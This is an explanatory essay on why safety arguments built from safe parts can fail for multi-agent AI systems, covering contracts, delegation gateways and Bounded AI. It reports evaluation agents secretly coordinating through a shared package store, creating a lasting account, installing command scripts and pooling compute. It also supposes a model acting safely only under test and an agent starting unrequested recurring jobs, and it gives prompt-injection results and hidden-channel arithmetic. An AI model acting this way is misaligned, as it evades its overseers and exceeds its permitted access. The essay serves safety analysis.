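A tree of agents stays within its original token budget if every agent in it obeys the conservation rule. Compositional safety arguments use similar reasoning. In such an argument, a whole system is judged safe because each part is safe and the parts fit together in a known way. For example, someone might argue that an agent has a limit because its planner, its retry loop and every subagent each have one.

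The argument needs five premises:

1. Every part keeps its own bound.
2. The bounds combine into an acceptable total.
3. The parts affect one another only through known channels.
4. Someone counts everything that the parts start.
5. The bounded quantity is the one that does the harm.

A well-built scaffold can make all five conditions true for tokens if the only harm at stake is the money spent on them, but any of the five can fail for other harms.

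### Contracts between parts

Software engineers have a standard method for such arguments, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part gets a contract that specifies what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds and a policy service that tells it how much it may pay. If the web shop used such a pair, the reasoning would run as follows:

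- Policy service: with no assumptions, it guarantees that every limit it supplies is valid.
- Refund agent: assuming that the limit is valid, it guarantees that no refund exceeds the limit.
- Both together: with no assumptions, no refund exceeds a valid limit.

The service guarantees exactly what the agent assumes, so an engineer can check each part separately. If the service sends the wrong limit, the agent can satisfy its contract and still pay too much.

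Combining two parts that rely on each other takes more care. Suppose the service calculates the limit from the agent's report of what the customer paid. Both parts could then fail without either breaking its guarantee, because each guarantee applies only if the other part keeps its own. Engineers prevent this by requiring each part to keep its guarantee at every step, provided that the other has kept its own through the previous step.

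Language models make these contracts harder to establish, because the same input can produce different outputs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, found no general framework for verifying a system of agents from its parts. ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, monitors an agent's tool calls during the run. The system reports each contract as idle, active or failed. "Active" means neither side has definitely broken the contract, but an obligation may still be pending.

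A contract also covers only what its author put in it. If the limit is £50 per refund, the agent can issue 200 refunds of £50 and cost the shop £10,000 without breaking the contract.

### Does every part keep its own bound?

Demski and Garrabrant, whose essay for MIRI contains the example of the stairs, argue that testing alone can't establish this for arbitrary programs. They imagine looking for a program that prints 1 forever, where a single 0 would be catastrophic. Nobody can understand the code, so the only evidence is what the program prints.

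Some programs print 1 for a long time and then print 0. Let *W*ₚ be the time before program *p* prints its first 0, or infinity if it never does. There are finitely many programs of length *L*, so their finite values of *W*ₚ have a maximum, *BB*(*L*). A tester who watches a program of length *L* for that long without seeing a 0 knows it will never print one. A shorter test would miss at least one program that eventually prints 0.

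*BB* is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function, so no computable rule for how long to test is enough for every program length. The average testing time also outgrows every computable function, because the worst program alone adds *BB*(*L*) divided by the number of programs, and that number grows only exponentially. Accepting only fast programs doesn't help either, because a slightly longer program can delay its first 0 enormously.

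Demski and Garrabrant concede that the problem would be easy if people could examine the code. This matters for agents because code outside the model can set the bound. If the model can't change the step counter or time limit, a programmer can read the few lines that enforce them and confirm that the loop stops, whatever the model writes.

Real agents are also finite, which makes the problem solvable in principle. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent with limits on its context, the values in that context and the running time of its tools. Such an agent must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state. A checker that can recognise a dangerous request could therefore simulate the agent until it stops or repeats a state.

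The simulation may take far too long. If the context holds *L* entries, each between 0 and *B*, a checker that can only observe the agent's responses may need

(*B* + 1)ᴸ + *L* − 1

observations. Ten entries with 256 possible values each require about 1.2 × 10²⁴, or 38 million years at a billion per second. Access to the agent's full description doesn't remove the difficulty in general. Franco and Gershenson prove that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, which puts it among problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

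These are worst-case results, and a developer can choose parts that are easy to check. Software can help with the checking. In *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), AI agents propose a contract for each function in a program, and a conventional checker tests the contracts mathematically. The system found confirmed defects in heavily tested code, including real drivers. Its checker explores runs only up to a set length, so a clean result doesn't rule out defects in longer runs.

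Ordinary testing can support a weaker claim. If 3,000 independent runs contain no violation, a developer can be about 95% confident that the violation rate is below 0.1%, provided that future runs resemble the tests. Demski and Garrabrant worry about a part that can tell tests from real use. It might behave well throughout training and fail only once, when failure would do the most damage. A low average violation rate would give little protection against such a failure.

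### Do the bounds combine into an acceptable total?

A designer who knows each part's spending limit can add the limits to get a limit on total spending. The probability of an accident can be bounded the same way. If each of 156 agents has at most a 0.1% chance of causing damage, the chance that any of them does is at most 15.6%, even if their failures are related. Someone who approved each agent at 0.1% may never have considered whether 15.6% is acceptable.

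Parts can also together cross a threshold that none of them comes near alone. According to OpenAI, sustained activity by many agents made their shared package store unavailable on 4 July 2026. A limit on each agent's requests would have protected the store only if whoever set it had accounted for the number of agents.

Selection pressure multiplies across steps, so requiring each step to be mild doesn't keep the whole run mild. If each of ten steps is quantilized to the top tenth of its options, a particular sequence can be ten billion times more likely than under the trusted source.

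A designer can turn this product into a sum by taking logarithms. Suppose the designer will let no sequence become more than *K* times likelier than under the source. If step *i* selects from the top fraction *q*ᵢ, it is enough that

log(1/*q*₁) + log(1/*q*₂) + … + log(1/*q*ₙ) ≤ log *K*.

This works like a token budget, since every step uses part of a fixed total, but the total runs out quickly. With *K* = 100 and ten equal steps, each step can raise a probability by a factor of only 100^(1/10), or about 1.58, which means choosing from the top 63% of options instead of the top 10%. If a parent then keeps the best of five complete runs, that choice uses another log 5. A user who runs the agent five times and keeps the result that looks best also uses log 5, although no scaffold would record it.

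### Do the parts affect one another only through known channels?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to work separately, but OpenAI had given them a shared login to its package store so that they could install software. OpenAI found that in May 2026 this login was enough for agents to leave notes where others could read them, creating the first message board without exploiting any flaw. After OpenAI rebuilt the store in July, agents created a new board by putting messages in the names of folders.

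Each agent's access to the store was reasonable on its own, and a review of one agent at a time would probably have approved it. The channel existed because many agents could read from and write to the same store. METR found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that they pooled computing power from separate evaluations. Capping each agent's reasoning therefore didn't cap the total reasoning that went into the shared project.

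Franco and Gershenson give a small mathematical example of the same weakness. Sender 1 and Sender 2 each only send their own number. Receiver 1 and Receiver 2 each run a dangerous program if they receive their own number, and otherwise stop immediately. All four agents are harmless alone, and so are the pairs of Sender 1 with Receiver 2 and Sender 2 with Receiver 1.

An inspector cannot make a list of approved agents such that two agents are safe together exactly when both are on the list. Each of the four agents belongs to one of the two harmless pairs, so all four would have to be on it. Sender 1 and Receiver 1 would then both be on the list, but they are dangerous together.

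The result rules out a perfect list, but a more cautious one can still work here. If the inspector tests each receiver with every number it might get, both receivers fail and stay off the list. This stricter test also rules out some harmless combinations. In the language of contracts, a receiver is safe only on the assumption that its number never arrives, and testing it in isolation does not reveal that assumption.

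Harm can also come from two actions that are each acceptable whatever messages arrive. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) represents what agents can do as a set of capabilities, with rules for which capabilities together produce another. Let cl(*A*) be everything an agent can reach from the set *A* by applying the rules repeatedly. Spera proves that for some sets *A* and *B*, neither cl(*A*) nor cl(*B*) contains anything forbidden, but cl(*A* ∪ *B*) does.

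An example with three capabilities is enough to prove that subagents can do together what none of them can do alone. In the web shop, the capabilities could be reading the customer list, sending email to outsiders, and leaking the customer list. The only rule is that reading and sending together make leaking possible. If one subagent can only read and another can only send, neither can leak the list alone, but they can leak it together.

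The theorem assumes that the two agents can pool what they have. The shop is still safe if nothing can pass from the reader to the sender, so controlling the channels remains worthwhile. Spera also acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known that safe parts can combine in this way. In a sample of 900 recorded tasks that used several tools, 42.6% contained a step with such a joint requirement. These were ordinary requirements, such as needing both flight and hotel prices to cost a trip, so the figure doesn't measure how often combinations do harm.

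A designer can check a group by listing everything its members can do between them, applying every rule until nothing new appears, and looking for a forbidden result. A computer can do this quickly, but writing down every rule is difficult, and the check will miss any combination that nobody thought of.

### How far a narrow channel helps

Closing every unwanted channel is easier when a part's output is very limited, as with nostalgebraist's model that only chose items to show a user. In his comment under the essay by abramdemski and Garrabrant, he also pointed out that engineers routinely restrict a model's output from outside the model. He thought this approach suited a part of a larger system better than an AI that acts directly on the world, because the designer controls what the part's output can influence.

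A typed command can carry far more information than a choice from a short list. There are 1,140 ways to choose three items from 20, so each choice carries about 10 bits. A command of 100 characters, drawn from the 95 on an English keyboard, can carry about 657 bits, and some of the possible commands delete data.

Restricting a very capable part to a small output contains it only if the output's effects are also limited. Over 1,000 rounds, choosing three items each round could transmit about 10,000 bits, enough for a 1,250-character note if another part knew how to read it. The folder names in the package store also had a simple purpose. A coding agent's output can't be this limited, so the restriction has to come later, for example by giving the finished program access to only one file and no network.

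### Does anyone count everything the parts start?

A scaffold can count only what passes through it. Suppose the agent that repairs the basket test also decides that the shop should repeat the test every hour. It creates a scheduled job that runs the test and sends each result to a model for comment, using the shop's own account with the provider. The agent finishes within its budget of $2, but at 10 cents a call, the job costs $876 a year. The proof of budget conservation still holds, but it covers only the tree of agents, which doesn't include the job.

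New accounts are harder to notice because they may cost nothing. On 26 June 2026, one of the agents in OpenAI's evaluations created a lasting user account on the package store. Over the following days, agents also installed scripts there that let them run commands. An alert on 27 June led responders to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. Responders found the account and the scripts on 5 July, after the store had failed. Stopping the agents earlier would have prevented further activity, but would not by itself have removed the account or any scripts they had already installed.

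The same applies to a program the agent leaves running in the background. A developer can deal with many of these cases by giving the agent a temporary computer and deleting it at the end of the run, along with any logins the agent received. That doesn't help with an email the agent sent or a job it created on somebody else's server.

The scaffold can reserve the full cost of ongoing work in advance. An hourly job that ends in one week makes 168 calls, so at 10 cents each the scaffold would have to reserve $16.80. If only $2 were available, it would reject the job or prompt the user for more money. A job with no end date has no finite cost to reserve, which is a good reason to require an end date.

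### Is the bounded quantity the one that does the harm?

A command that deletes a database may be only 20 tokens long. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, writing it costs $0.0008, and first reading 10,000 cached tokens of conversation adds $0.002. A budget small enough to prevent this call would prevent nearly every other call too.

A delegation budget gives different harms separate limits. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines one with six ceilings, which might apply to the web shop like this:

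| Ceiling | Example in the web shop |
|---|---|
| Delegation depth | At most two layers of subagents |
| Cumulative blast radius | A cap on the combined importance of the systems the agents touch |
| Irreversible effects | At most two refunds |
| Sensitivity class | No data more confidential than order totals |
| Cross-domain composition | A limit on combining actions from different areas, such as payments and email |
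| Compute cost | At most $2 |

A gateway outside the model keeps the running totals and checks every tool call before it takes effect. The agent can't raise a ceiling, and a subagent's ceilings can't be higher than its parent's.

Each agent also has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (*R*), the types of action it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*), and the combinations of actions it may not perform (*X*). When a parent delegates, the gateway combines the parent's scope with the scope for the subagent's role:

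(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

The subagent gets only the permissions that its role and its parent's scope both contain, and every prohibition from either. If the role includes the payment system but the parent has no access to it, the subagent has no access either. A subagent's scope therefore can't be broader than its parent's.

Muruaga proves that no agent in a chain can reach a resource that its parent can't. Each resource has a blast-radius score between 0 and 1, which depends on how many people or systems it affects, how hard the damage is to undo, and how sensitive the data is. An agent can use a resource only if its scope includes it and the score fits within what is left of its ceiling. A subagent's ceiling is never higher than its parent's, and whatever the parent has already used counts against the subagent too, so the amount left can't grow.

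By default, the ceiling falls to 70% of its previous value at each step. A main agent with a ceiling of 1 can use a production database, which scores 0.88. Its subagent has a ceiling of 0.7, so it can't use the database or a customer's personal record, which scores 0.72. The next subagent down has a ceiling of 0.49 and can still use a shared team document, which scores 0.40.

This guarantee compares each agent with its parent but doesn't add up what siblings use. If three subagents each had a ceiling of 0.7 and counted only their own use, they could use 2.1 between them, more than twice the parent's ceiling. A shared total or the conservation rule for tokens would fix this. People also assign the scores, so if nobody realises that the price table is live, it may get a low score, and any agent could then change it.

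A second guarantee covers combinations of actions, such as reading the customer list and emailing outsiders. Suppose every forbidden outcome requires some pair of action types, the list *X* includes such a pair for each outcome, and the gateway approves actions one at a time. Then no sequence of approved actions can produce a forbidden outcome, because when an agent attempts the second action of a pair, the first is already in the session's history and the gateway refuses. If the gateway didn't approve actions one at a time, two subagents could complete a pair simultaneously, which is the same kind of problem that locking a shared balance prevents.

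Muruaga tested the system mainly on attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads. In InjecAgent, a public set of such attacks, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. Removing one pair from the list let 39.9% of them through, so the guarantee depends heavily on a complete list. Even with the full list, 60.4% of the 510 attacks that aimed to do direct harm succeeded. The successful attacks needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take.

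In another test, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. The test is also informative about agents that overreach, because the result depends very little on why a model would make the call. Attempts to send data out never succeeded. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive actions and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as adding a false calendar entry. Most successful attacks used the same type of action as the user's real task, so the gateway couldn't distinguish the two.

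Agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks, with the rate falling by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval and by 8.6 points when a simulated user could approve some of them. All the tests used artificial environments, and Muruaga designed the attacks meant to adapt to the system. One of these attacks got through by reading data in one session and sending it in another, because the gateway's history covers only a single session.

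### Bounded AI

The gateway limits what an agent may do without making the model less capable. A proposal called Bounded AI would limit the system's capabilities too. Its supporters assume that researchers may not learn in time how to make arbitrarily powerful AI safe, and that nobody will stop or greatly slow its development. They therefore want systems that are very capable in a chosen domain but too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. They hope such systems could provide many of the benefits people expect from superintelligence.

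The developer would specify how large the system's effects can be inside and outside its domain, and how reliably people can interrupt each kind of effect. Interruption is a second layer of protection, so it must be better when the developer is less certain about the limit on effects. It works only if people can notice the harm before it becomes unacceptable.

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the supporters' best existing example. It removed a bottleneck in biology and has no general ability to plan or act. Supporters also argue that safe, profitable systems like it would weaken the case for racing to build unlimited ones. Judging parts separately can miss that a scaffold gives a model abilities it lacks alone, or that monitoring takes some away. The supporters' specification avoids this mistake because it applies to the whole system.

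The useful abilities are often also the dangerous ones, which is a serious difficulty. An AI that can find software flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit. Medical research and psychotherapy raise similar problems. The developer also has to understand the domain well enough to know what a safe effect looks like. This rules out automating AI safety research as a whole, though perhaps not some easily checked pieces of it.

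Early proponents of Bounded AI were encouraged by the uneven abilities of language models in early 2025, when a model could answer doctoral-level questions and still play noughts and crosses badly. General-purpose models have since improved in so many fields that developers can't count on such gaps. They would have to create the limits deliberately, for example by training a drug-research model without material on politics and society. They would also have to prevent the system from removing those limits, because the ability to act independently helps with most goals.

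Critics add that a bounded system doesn't stop anyone else from building an unbounded one. Some would therefore judge a bounded system by whether it can help prevent that, which may take more power than its limits allow.

Even if all developers accepted the limits, they would have to watch how users connected their systems. One system might design molecules, another plan laboratory work and a third order supplies, each within its domain. Together, they could make a substance that none could make alone. Each developer's specification would still be accurate for its own system, but none would cover the combination.
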